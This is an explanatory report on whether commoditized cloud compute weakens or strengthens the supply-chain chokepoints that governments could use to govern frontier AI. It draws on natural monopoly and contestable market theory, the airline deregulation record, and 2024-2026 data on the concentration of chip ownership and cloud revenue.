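# Does commoditized cloud compute weaken or strengthen the chokepoints for governing frontier AI?

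## What is a compute chokepoint, and what would commoditization change?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, together with the hardware that supplies it. Most of that hardware consists of accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training produces a working model from a large body of data, and inference is running the finished model for users. Both use accelerators in very large numbers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. To add up different makes of chip, Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's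 and multiplying by the number of chips.

Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, make very little of this hardware. They depend on a chain of suppliers, and at some stages only one or three firms can do the job. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers and substitutes that a rule placed on those suppliers reaches nearly everyone downstream. Chokepoints appeal to governments because a rule for three companies is easier to write and check than a rule for everybody who might train a dangerous model.

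Commoditization happens when suppliers' products become interchangeable, as wheat is, so that buyers choose on price and can switch easily. Developers rent most of their accelerators from cloud companies. If an hour on one company's chips became as good as an hour on any other's, the cloud would look much less like a chokepoint. Whether that would matter for AI governance depends on the rest of the supply chain.

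### From the lithography machine to the developer

The chain begins with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. Makers of advanced logic chips, which do the calculating, and makers of advanced memory chips both buy them, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025.

The next step is fabrication, and Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three firms make it: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging then joins the logic and memory into one unit, and TSMC dominates that step too. Logic chips leave the factory about sixteen weeks before the finished accelerator ships,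 and packaging happens about halfway through that period.

Although chips are designed before they are made, the designers stand commercially between the factories and the buyers. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), Nvidia leads, followed by AMD and by Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google. Most of these companies own no factories. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists among its risk factors the company's reliance on outside foundries for wafers and on subcontractors for assembly, testing and packaging.

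The accelerators then go into data centres, where operators wire thousands of them together and supply the power and cooling. Some operators are hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle). Others are neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out accelerators. Any firm that rents out accelerators is a compute provider, and the raw computing it rents out is called infrastructure as a service. The developer comes last in the chain.

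Akimitsu (2026), an economist at the State University of New York, compares several of these stages in *Artificial Intelligence* using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same score.

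| Stage | Main suppliers | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |

The cloud figure is based on revenue from all cloud services, including web hosting, and Akimitsu uses it as a proxy for installed computing capacity. Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of it at the end of 2025. Even so, the cloud is the least concentrated stage in the table by such a wide margin that the ordering is hard to dispute.

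A chokepoint is also different from a shortage, though people often use "bottleneck" for both. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Logic was easier to get because phones and personal computers use most of it, but it was still a chokepoint because almost all of it came from TSMC. Regulation of memory or packaging would fall almost entirely on AI, while regulation of advanced logic would also affect the phone industry.

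### Four properties, three uses

The standard case for governing AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Compute is physical, and Sastry and colleagues argue that it has four properties that the other inputs lack or have only in part.

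*Detectability* means that outsiders can notice large-scale use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and need permits, a grid connection and a very large building. But most large data centres hold ordinary servers, so a satellite image of one does not show whether anyone inside is training a model.

Chips are *excludable* because their holder can keep others from using them, in the last resort by unplugging them. Nobody can do that with an idea. For example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are also *rivalrous*, meaning that two customers cannot use the same capacity at once.

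*Quantifiability* means that compute can be measured in units. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. The size of a training run is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used this measure to set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. No one could write a comparable rule about talent, because the closest thing it has to a unit is the citation count.

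The last property is *supply chain concentration*, shown in the table above. It persists because it is so hard for new suppliers to enter the market. EUV lithography, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate data low on detectability and concentration, and algorithms low on detectability and excludability. These ratings are the contributors' judgments, not measurements, but the broad contrast between hardware and information is sound.

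These properties could let a government do three things. Visibility is knowing who is developing advanced AI and on what scale, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report very large training jobs or by keeping an international register of AI chips. Allocation is changing who gets compute. Governments already do this when they give academics subsidised computing time and when they forbid the export of advanced chips to a rival. Enforcement is acting against someone who breaks a rule. Proposals include withdrawing a violator's access to compute and building chips that will not start a risky training run until several parties have approved it. Sastry and colleagues present these as options, disagree among themselves about which are desirable, and warn that careless versions would threaten privacy and concentrate power.

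Three of the four properties belong to physical objects. A chip is just as easy to count, and a 25-megawatt building just as easy to notice, whether three firms own all such buildings or three hundred do. The fourth, concentration, describes the market and can change. Sastry and colleagues call it a factor that enhances the other three. For example, when one provider turns a customer away, the customer loses access to compute only if every other suitable provider also refuses. With three providers, that takes three refusals. Concentration also makes usage easier to count. Each provider can measure its own customer's usage exactly, but when a customer spreads work over ten providers, someone has to add up their figures to get the total.

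Concentration can change at one layer of the compute supply chain without changing at the others. Sastry and colleagues illustrate it with lithography, fabrication, chip design and cloud services as a group, as if all four had to change together. But if a hundred new cloud companies opened next year, they would all still buy accelerators made in the same few factories.

### Owners, landlords and users

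Discussions of "who controls compute" tend to conflate owning accelerators, renting them out, and using them. One company can do all three, or just one.

OpenAI and Anthropic are users that own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Google fills every role. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and the rest is split between its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and products such as search and advertising. Meta owned many accelerators but had no cloud division in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, and was renting extra capacity from Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers.

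AI developers can even rent compute from their rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that its competitor xAI had built for itself, along with part of a second site. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at around 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Different rules apply to each role. Export controls govern the sale of chips, so they affect who may own them. Compute thresholds apply to the user. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules apply to the provider renting out the chips, which must verify who its customers are and sometimes report or refuse them. A KYC rule would cover Anthropic through each of its several providers, but not Google DeepMind, which trains on its parent company's chips. Where Microsoft rents out a neocloud's machines, one firm knows the customer and another can shut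 off the machines, so a rule has to specify which of them must act.

Even "user" can be hard to define. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company serves a developer's model through its own sales channel, the developer may have no operational control over the chips that run it. The way these arrangements are counted changes a developer's estimated compute by 10 to 25%.

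Frontier developers are also a minority of compute users. The five with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, scientific and image models, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Screening every rental would mostly mean checking customers the rule isn't meant to find, which is one reason proposals usually cover only rentals above a certain size.

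### Many suppliers, or interchangeable ones?

Commoditization depends on whether suppliers are interchangeable, which can't be measured by counting them. Two petrol stations at the same crossroads are interchangeable even though there are only two, whereas a city's restaurants are numerous but differ from one another.

Three companies make high-bandwidth memory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that Nvidia names all three as suppliers, which suggests that their products are at least partly interchangeable. But substitutes are of little use to buyers when none are available. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes all three companies as effectively sold out, with large customers reportedly offering to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

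Compute providers, like restaurants, tend not to be interchangeable. Dozens of neoclouds exist, but a frontier training run typically needs tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network, which a firm with 2,000 GPUs cannot offer. Moving software tuned for Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's also takes work. A university group adapting a small model may well be buying in something close to a commodity market already, but OpenAI is not.

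A developer that one provider has refused needs another provider it can easily switch to. Even with many providers, the refusal is still a setback if switching takes a year of engineering. If only three providers exist and their products are identical, the developer can switch in an afternoon, but a regulator can make all three follow the same rule. Oversight is hardest when there are many providers, all equally good for a frontier-scale job.

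### The case for worry and the case against

On one view, cheap and interchangeable compute would let developers avoid any single gatekeeper, and governments would lose a means of control that they could not easily rebuild. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a strong version of the underlying concern. It examines what would have to remain true for governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development if they ever decided to. The plan it studies would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. The plan fails if hardware spreads too widely to find. Barnett argues that the absolute number of untracked chips matters, rather than their share. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold accelerators equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. If 5% of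 these went untracked, that would be a million H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI estimates is enough for dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Someone would still have to gather the untracked chips into large clusters or train across many small ones.

Barnett's argument is about where the hardware is, but commoditization changes the terms on which people rent it. An hour of computing at one hyperscaler could be interchangeable with an hour at a competitor while both companies' data centers remained easy to see. Commoditization would bear on Barnett's argument only if it also drew in many small operators in many places, which is plausible but a separate claim.

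The opposing view holds that commoditized cloud compute would leave the main chokepoint, further up the supply chain, intact and might make standard rules easier to apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could verify an international AI agreement, bases its chip-tracking scheme on ASML, TSMC and the three memory makers, none of which a crowded cloud market would displace. Barnett agrees at least that tracking new production looks considerably easier than tracking chips already distributed. In discussing chip tracking, Sastry and colleagues cite a US law that requires any business receiving more than $10,000 in cash, in one transaction or related ones, to report it to the tax authorities. The law covers thousands of car dealers and jewellers and doesn't need a concentrated market, because cash is uniform and easy to count. Compute sold in standard units under standard contracts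 might support a similar rule. However, a reporting duty only informs the government after the money has changed hands, and a dealer who ignores it may win business from one who complies.

The upstream chokepoint governs the flow of new chips but does little about the millions already installed. TSMC knows how many accelerators it has made and who ordered them, but not what anyone is running on them today. A government that wants to limit how many accelerators a rival country obtains can largely ignore the cloud market. But to stop a particular customer halfway through a training run, it needs the cooperation of whoever holds the chips, so it matters a great deal how many such firms there are and how easily the customer can switch between them.

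## When does a market stay in a few hands? Natural monopoly and contestable markets

Economists have two theories that help explain why some industries settle into one or two firms while others hold hundreds. Natural monopoly theory explains how costs determine the number of firms that could supply a market most cheaply. Contestable market theory explains when the threat of entry forces a firm that has a market to itself to price as if it had rivals. Both grew out of arguments about utilities, railways and airlines, but they apply just as well to firms that make chips or rent them out.

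### The cost of splitting the work

People used the term "natural monopoly" loosely for more than a century, mostly for industries with expensive networks. The American economist William Baumol gave it a precise meaning in 1977. In his definition, which the economist Eli Noam quotes, it is an industry in which "multifirm production is more costly than production by a monopoly". Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, puts the condition in symbols. If C(q) is the cost of producing an amount q, and customers want a total of Q, the industry is a natural monopoly when

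C(Q) < C(q<sub>1</sub>) + C(q<sub>2</sub>) + … + C(q<sub>k</sub>)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more firms. Economists call a cost function like this subadditive. The condition concerns costs and not the number of sellers, so a natural monopoly may have ten firms in it, all wasting money, and a firm that is alone because it holds a patent may not be a natural monopoly at all.

If a firm's average cost falls all the way up to Q, the condition must hold. Any firm making only part of Q then has a higher average cost than one firm making all of it, so splitting production always raises the total cost.

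But a market can be a natural monopoly even where average cost is rising. In Joskow's example, a firm's costs are C = 1 + q², so its average cost falls until q reaches 1 and then rises. At a total output of Q = 1.2, where average cost is already rising, one firm spends 2.44, while two equal firms spend 2.72 between them because each pays the fixed cost of 1. Two firms are cheaper only when Q is above √2, or about 1.41. At Q = 2, one firm spends 5 and two firms spend 4 between them.

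A hypothetical compute provider pays $500 million a year for engineers, software and a sales force, however much it sells, plus $1.50 for each GPU-hour (one accelerator rented for one hour). An accelerator running nonstop supplies 8,760 GPU-hours a year.

| GPU-hours sold per year | Accelerators needed, running nonstop | Average cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 11,400 | $6.50 |
| 1 billion | 114,000 | $2.00 |
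| 2.5 billion | 285,000 | $1.70 |
| 5 billion | 571,000 | $1.60 |

Average cost falls at every size, so this is a natural monopoly by definition. If customers want 5 billion hours, one firm can supply them at $1.60 each, while two firms with half the market each would need $1.70. The monopoly avoids a second $500 million fixed cost, about 6% of what two firms would spend. Most customers would gladly pay 6% more to have a choice of supplier. Five firms would cost 25% more than one, which might still be tolerable, but fifty would cost four times as much. The formal test only classifies a market as a natural monopoly or not, and Joskow warns that in practice no bright line separates natural monopolies from imperfectly competitive industries. The amount that splitting the market adds to costs is much more informative.

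Real providers also sell storage, networking and ordinary servers, and when a firm sells several products, falling average cost is not enough to make it a natural monopoly. Joskow discusses the cost function C = q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> + (q<sub>1</sub>q<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>, in which doubling both outputs less than doubles the cost. Yet eight units of each product cost 20 if one firm makes both and 16 if two specialists make one each. A natural monopoly in several products also needs economies of scope, which are savings from making different products in the same firm. A hyperscaler has them if its existing storage and security systems can serve accelerator customers at little extra cost. A neocloud that sells almost nothing except accelerator time is betting that those savings are small.

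### How many firms fit

Minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which a firm's average cost reaches its lowest level. Dividing total demand by this output gives a rough count of the firms a market can hold. Baumol and Lee (1991), in *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development*, give the example of a product that a firm makes most cheaply at 10 million units a year. If Americans want 30 million units a year and the country is closed to trade, the American market has room for three firms. With the same technology, a world market of 100 million units has room for ten.

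The invented provider's average cost keeps falling as output grows, so it has no strict minimum efficient scale. A practical substitute is the output at which average cost is within 10% of the $1.50 floor, about 3.3 billion hours a year, or 380,000 accelerators. A market of 5 billion hours has room for only one firm of that size. But the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 could supply about 175 billion hours a year, and a rental market that large would have room for about fifty. Market growth alone can therefore turn a natural monopoly into a market with room for many firms, if fixed costs don't grow too.

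The accuracy of such a count depends on how the market is defined. Joskow notes that a supermarket may be a natural monopoly within its own neighbourhood and still have no power over prices, because customers can drive to the next one. Compute rental also has at least two markets. The market for small jobs is much larger than the scale a provider needs, but a frontier-scale cluster requires a far larger minimum investment, and only a handful of customers want one.

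A gas company's average cost may stop falling once it has, say, 3 million customers, but laying two sets of pipes under the same street would still be wasteful. Compute providers have less of this problem, since a data centre can serve customers hundreds of miles away.

### When the threat of entry is enough

Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued in a 1982 book that even when a market has room for only one firm, that firm may not be able to overcharge. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol 1982) summarises the theory, which rests on three conditions. Newcomers must have the same technology as the incumbent and a product that customers consider just as good. They must be able to leave without losing money, apart from ordinary wear and depreciation. And they must be able to enter, sell and leave before the incumbent changes its price.

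If the sole provider in the invented market of 5 billion hours charges $1.80 an hour when its cost is $1.60, a newcomer can copy its operation, charge $1.79 and take every customer. The newcomer earns 19 cents an hour on about 96 million hours a week, or $18 million a week. When the incumbent cuts its price, the newcomer sells its assets and leaves. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. The incumbent can prevent it only by charging $1.60 from the start, so the market has one firm but no monopoly price. Baumol concluded that high concentration and a history without entry may be "signs of virtue, not of vice".

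Contestability matters for governance as well as prices. If the only provider in a contestable market turned away a customer willing to pay the full cost, another firm could step in within weeks. A regulator would therefore be wrong to assume that a sole provider in such a market is a chokepoint.

Baumol also found that a growing market can be open to entry that wastes money. Suppose demand will double from 10 units to 20, and building capacity costs $10 plus $1 per unit. The incumbent builds 10 units now for $20 and will add 10 later for another $20, because capacity that sits idle for years costs more in interest than it saves. It can't overcharge on the first 10 units to help pay for the next 10, since a rival that built only the first 10 would undercut it. So the added units must pay for themselves at $2 each. A newcomer that then builds all 20 at once pays $30, or $1.50 each, and can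 undercut the incumbent, even though 10 of its units duplicate existing capacity. Baumol's proof leaves out the newcomer's fear that the incumbent will cut its price in response. That is a large omission, because the incumbent has already paid for its old plant and can cut deeply.

### What a chip is worth on the way out

Of the three conditions, leaving without loss depends most on the kind of equipment a firm has bought. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a newcomer buys an accelerator for $30,000, rents it out for every hour of a year, then quits and sells the chip for $20,000. It has lost $10,000 over 8,760 hours, or about $1.14 an hour. Entry pays only if the rental price covers that loss and the running costs. If the chip sells for only $5,000, the loss is about $2.85 an hour.

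Only part of that loss is sunk, because chips lose value with age whoever owns them. Suppose a year-old chip is worth $20,000 to a firm that keeps using it, but a firm that is quitting gets only $5,000 because it has to sell in a hurry. Then every provider bears $1.14 of the hourly loss, and only a firm that leaves bears the other $1.71. An incumbent that means to stay can therefore charge up to $1.71 an hour above its own costs before a hit-and-run entrant would find it profitable to come in. That gap doubles if the entrant's chips sit idle half the time, and it shrinks to 57 cents if the entrant stays for three years before taking the same $15,000 loss.

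Joskow argues that the case for regulating a natural monopoly requires both large economies of scale and long-lived sunk costs that make up much of total costs. When both are present, he describes a "war of attrition" that can follow. Two firms build, prices fall to the bare cost of running the equipment, and one firm gives up. The survivor then charges a monopoly price, and nobody enters because potential entrants foresee another price war. Early electricity distributors, urban transit lines and cable television companies went through this. A market with many suppliers and falling prices can therefore be in the early stage of becoming a monopoly.

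### The critics

Joskow calls the theory of contestable markets "an intellectual diversion" that at best clarified why sunk costs matter. His main objection is that the theory holds only if firms can build or remove capacity faster than incumbents can change their prices, and in most industries prices change faster than capacity. This is also true of compute, where a provider can change its prices overnight but a large data centre takes many months to build.

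William Shepherd, who attacked contestability theory in the 1980s, thought "ultra-free entry" would have been a more honest name for it. He argued that two of its assumptions conflict. An incumbent may well ignore a small entrant, but such an entrant can't discipline it. An entrant large enough to take the whole market would, but any incumbent would respond to that threat. *Contestability vs. Competition* (Shepherd 1995) repeats the criticism and adds that the theory breaks down when its conditions hold only approximately.

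Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds raised that last objection in 1983, and the invented market illustrates it. Suppose that entry involves a sunk cost of $20 million, only 0.25% of the annual cost of supplying the market, and that the incumbent matches any rival's price within a week. The newcomer would earn $18 million before the price fell and lose $2 million overall. So it stays out, and the incumbent keeps charging $1.80, more than 12% above cost. If the incumbent took a year to respond, the same sunk cost would protect a markup of less than half a cent. A newcomer weighs the sunk cost against the profit it can earn before the incumbent reacts, so even a tiny sunk cost can protect a large markup when the reaction is quick.

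Amavilah (2012), in *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig's Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure*, reports that two other reviewers, William Brock and Michael Spence, questioned whether entrants could get the same technology as incumbents. This is a serious doubt about chips, because a new designer must match both the processor and the software that customers already use.

Baumol had said from the beginning that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and that he meant the idea as a benchmark. Baumol and Lee cite studies by Ioannis Kessides which suggest that small departures from perfect contestability worsen market behaviour only slightly, but they accept that only evidence can settle whether this is true.

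Their best reply is that a newcomer that signs up customers before it builds anything doesn't need to fear a price cut, because the customers have already committed. The incumbent can protect itself only by offering good prices all along. Stefanadis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argues that the crucial test of contestability is how costly such contracts are to arrange. This argument fits compute well, since a developer's multi-year commitment can underwrite a new data centre. But incumbents can sign long contracts too, and Joskow lists these among the ways to shut rivals out.

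Baumol and Lee also point out that some potential entrants have already paid their sunk costs elsewhere. A French manufacturer can start selling in Spain without building another factory. In Nigeria, the state electricity company was so unreliable that 165 of the 179 manufacturers they discuss had their own generators. On average, 75% of that generating capacity stood idle, but the law barred the owners from selling the surplus. Lifting the ban would have created many new competitors without new investment. Similarly, a company that has built a large cluster for its own AI work can rent it out, as xAI did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

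### The airline test

The theory's main example was the American airline industry, which Congress deregulated in 1978. Elizabeth Bailey, who helped develop the theory, sat on the board that had controlled fares and routes. Bailey and Panzar (1981), in *The Contestability of Airline Markets During the Transition to Deregulation*, argued that many routes were natural monopolies that nobody needed to regulate. Large aircraft cost less per seat, so a route with few passengers is cheapest to serve with one carrier, and in January 1980, 1,161 of the 1,686 nonstop routes had only one. But an airline can move its aircraft to another route at little cost. The sunk investments were in runways and terminals, which belonged to the cities.

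Bailey and Panzar used leftover price controls as a rough test of the theory. The rules let small regional carriers charge 30% or more above a standard fare but limited big national carriers to much smaller increases. On monopoly routes of more than 600 miles, which national carriers could easily have entered, about 85% of the regional carriers' fares were near the national carriers' ceiling. On routes of 201 to 400 miles, where national carriers were less of a threat, regional carriers priced above that ceiling 75% of the time. The pattern fits the theory, although the standard fare also understated the cost of short flights, which would have raised those prices anyway.

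The same study also found signs that entry could be difficult. Airlines started 449 new nonstop services in the year to July 1979, and in all but nine cases the carrier already operated from at least one of the two airports. Airlines could also struggle to get gates that stood empty. Laker Airways could get no space at Kennedy airport in New York, though another airline's terminal had room to spare, so it sold tickets elsewhere in the city and took passengers to the airport by bus.

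Later evidence gave contestability theory less support. *Concentration, Potential Entry, and Performance in the Airline Industry* (Hurdle et al., 1989) found that airline markets did not meet the conditions for perfect contestability. The model that best explained fares combined the concentration of airlines on a route with the number of potential entrants that scale and scope didn't put at a serious disadvantage. Gayle and Wu (2013) found that incumbents may not treat a rival as a threat even when it already serves both airports on a route. Incumbents cut fares more if the rival had a hub at one end, and raised them if the rival was an alliance partner. By analogy, a neocloud that depends on renting capacity to Microsoft may do little to restrain Microsoft's own prices.

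By 1991 Baumol and Lee conceded that air travel was "considerably less contestable than had been thought", though still far from the opposite extreme. Deregulation was not a failure, since several major airlines competed on about 90% of routes, according to the Cato Institute's *Competition without Apology*. But that competition is between airlines already flying and owes little to outsiders who might enter. The airline record supports a modest version of the theory, in which potential entrants restrain prices somewhat if they already hold the scarce assets that entry requires.

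### What to look for in cloud and chip markets

*Contestability* (Evenden and Williams, 2000) identifies judging how contestable a real market is as one of the main problems left over from the debate. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) rejects the claim that AI models are themselves a natural monopoly, but that dispute is separate from the markets for chips and cloud services. A regulator could learn most of what it needs to know about the chip and cloud markets from five kinds of fact.

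- Scale economies relative to the size of the market. The useful figure is how much more it would cost to have three or ten suppliers instead of one, worked out separately for frontier-scale clusters and for small jobs.
- The share of an entrant's spending that is sunk. A provider can resell its accelerators, at some price. A chip designer whose product fails has nothing to sell that would recover the engineering work.
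- The cost of switching. A customer that buys 10 million GPU-hours a year and would have to spend $5 million adapting its software needs a discount of 50 cents an hour just to break even in the first year.
- Access to scarce inputs. Grid connections, high-bandwidth memory and early deliveries of new chips could play the part that gates played at Kennedy, especially if incumbents have reserved them under long contracts.
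- The speed of entry compared with the speed of the incumbent's response. A firm that already has powered buildings, or a signed customer, can enter much more credibly than one that still needs a site.

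## Is the AI cloud market concentrating or opening up?

Ownership of AI chips became more concentrated between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but the largest cloud companies' share of cloud revenue slipped during 2026. These trends are compatible because many AI chips are never rented out and much cloud revenue is unrelated to AI. A start-up renting eight GPUs for a weekend also faces a very different market from a developer renting a whole data centre.

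### Four measures of concentration

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, estimates what businesses pay for cloud infrastructure each quarter, in releases such as *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). Synergy's market-share figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The venture capitalist Tunguz sorts Nvidia's sales by type of buyer in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026).

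| Measure | Source | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers' share of AI compute owned | Epoch AI | 63% (Q1 2024) | 71% (Q4 2025) |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google's share of all cloud infrastructure revenue | Synergy Research Group | 63% (Q3 2025) | 61% (Q3 2026) |
| The same three companies' share of public cloud revenue only | Synergy Research Group | 67% (Q3 2025) | 67% (Q2 2026) |
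| Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales | Tunguz | 55% (Nvidia's second quarter) | 56% (Nvidia's third quarter) |

Epoch AI credits a chip to the company that controls it, even when another company rents it. It counts the chip from when the maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. A less precise version of the ownership estimate, from about 60% to about two-thirds, also circulates. It shows nearly the same rise, but the exact figures are better to use.

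The hyperscalers' share of the rental market could be higher or lower than 71%. Meta had no cloud division when Epoch AI made its estimate, and Google kept about half of its chips for its own work. The remaining 29% includes neoclouds, but also Chinese companies, national AI projects, research laboratories and firms that buy chips for themselves. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of that 29%.

Synergy measures spending, not the number of machines. Its broad figure covers raw computing, ready-made platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. The top three companies' share of this market rose from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later, then fell back to 61%. The 67% share for mid-2026 isn't comparable with the 63% for late 2025 because it leaves out private clouds. That narrower share was already 67% in the third quarter of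 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*.

The broad figure fell because Amazon's share dropped from 29% to 26% in a year. Google's share rose from 13% to 16%, and Microsoft's fell by a point. Amazon's cloud sales still grew 39%, in a market that grew 55% to $168 billion a quarter. The published shares imply that the top three's revenue grew about 52% over the year and everyone else's about 65%. The sum of the three companies' squared shares fell from 1,410 in late 2025, which matches Akimitsu's index for the cloud, to 1,293 in late 2026.

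Several of the newcomers to this apparently opening market do not rent out their own machines. According to Haranas, Anthropic now has 2% of the market, and the top twenty also includes OpenAI, Snowflake and Databricks. These companies sell models or software that run mostly on rented hardware, much of it from the same three hyperscalers. Anthropic's 2% equals the whole fall in the top three's share. Synergy's revenue shares are therefore a poor guide to who could switch off a training run.

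Nvidia's sales are a better guide to where new hardware is going. In its latest quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of data-centre equipment, and neoclouds and AI laboratories bought $47.5 billion. These figures understate the hyperscalers' position because they omit the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's own chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide. Excluding those chips, the five hyperscalers owned roughly 64% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, compared with 56% of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre sales. This is only a hint that new chips are spreading a little more widely than old ones, because it compares a share of computing power with a share of dollars, and the remaining stock still includes Amazon's and Huawei's chips.

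### Who has come in

Nobody has an exact count of neoclouds. *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave* (Scott, 2026) cites an industry review that puts the number at about 200. Epoch AI names CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda and says there are at least dozens more. According to Synergy Research Group, only nine neoclouds were among the forty largest cloud providers by revenue in mid-2026. If the count of 200 is right, about 190 neoclouds are too small to make that list.

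Scott describes reviewers who deliberately put a fault into a rack of Nvidia chips to see how providers would cope, and who ranked CoreWeave and Nebius at the top. Such a test is useful only if providers differ in how well they handle faults. Fault handling matters most for large training runs, where thousands of chips work in step and one failure can stall all of them. Someone running a short job on eight chips can restart it.

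A well-financed newcomer can grow quickly. CoreWeave went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion of quarterly revenue in about two years and joined the ten largest cloud providers, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. That is fast for a business that needs power lines and buildings, but far too slow for the hit-and-run entry Baumol described.

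Much of that growth came from one customer, Microsoft, which supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's prospectus for its 2025 share listing. Microsoft also competes with CoreWeave for customers, and it can rent out CoreWeave's machines under its own name. A neocloud in that position adds hardware to the market but little independent competition.

Developers have also started renting out data centres they built for themselves. In the largest known case, Anthropic leases capacity at the Colossus sites, which SpaceX has owned since it bought xAI in 2026. The lease runs through May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in the first two months, according to the share prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II at the time, so two rival developers now work partly from the same site.

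Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) counts payments over the full term, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any time is closer to three months of payments, or $3.75 billion. That is still large for SpaceX, whose AI division lost $2.469 billion in a single quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026).

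The lease also explains how SpaceX became the sixth-largest cloud provider. SpaceX's 3% share of a $168 billion quarterly market is about $5 billion, and Anthropic's rent would be roughly three-quarters of that. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would probably drop well down the ranking.

SpaceX bought the equipment before it had a tenant, and it can leave the rental market at little cost by using the chips for its own models again. That makes it the closest thing to hit-and-run entry in the AI cloud market. Being able to leave so easily also makes SpaceX an unreliable supplier, because it would most want its chips back when compute was scarcest.

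### Power, borrowing and ageing chips

A new provider first needs a site with electricity. Sean (2026), in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud*, reports that the three largest clouds were all short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Sites are also becoming harder to secure in the United States. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local data-centre measures on ballots in ten states on 3 November. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

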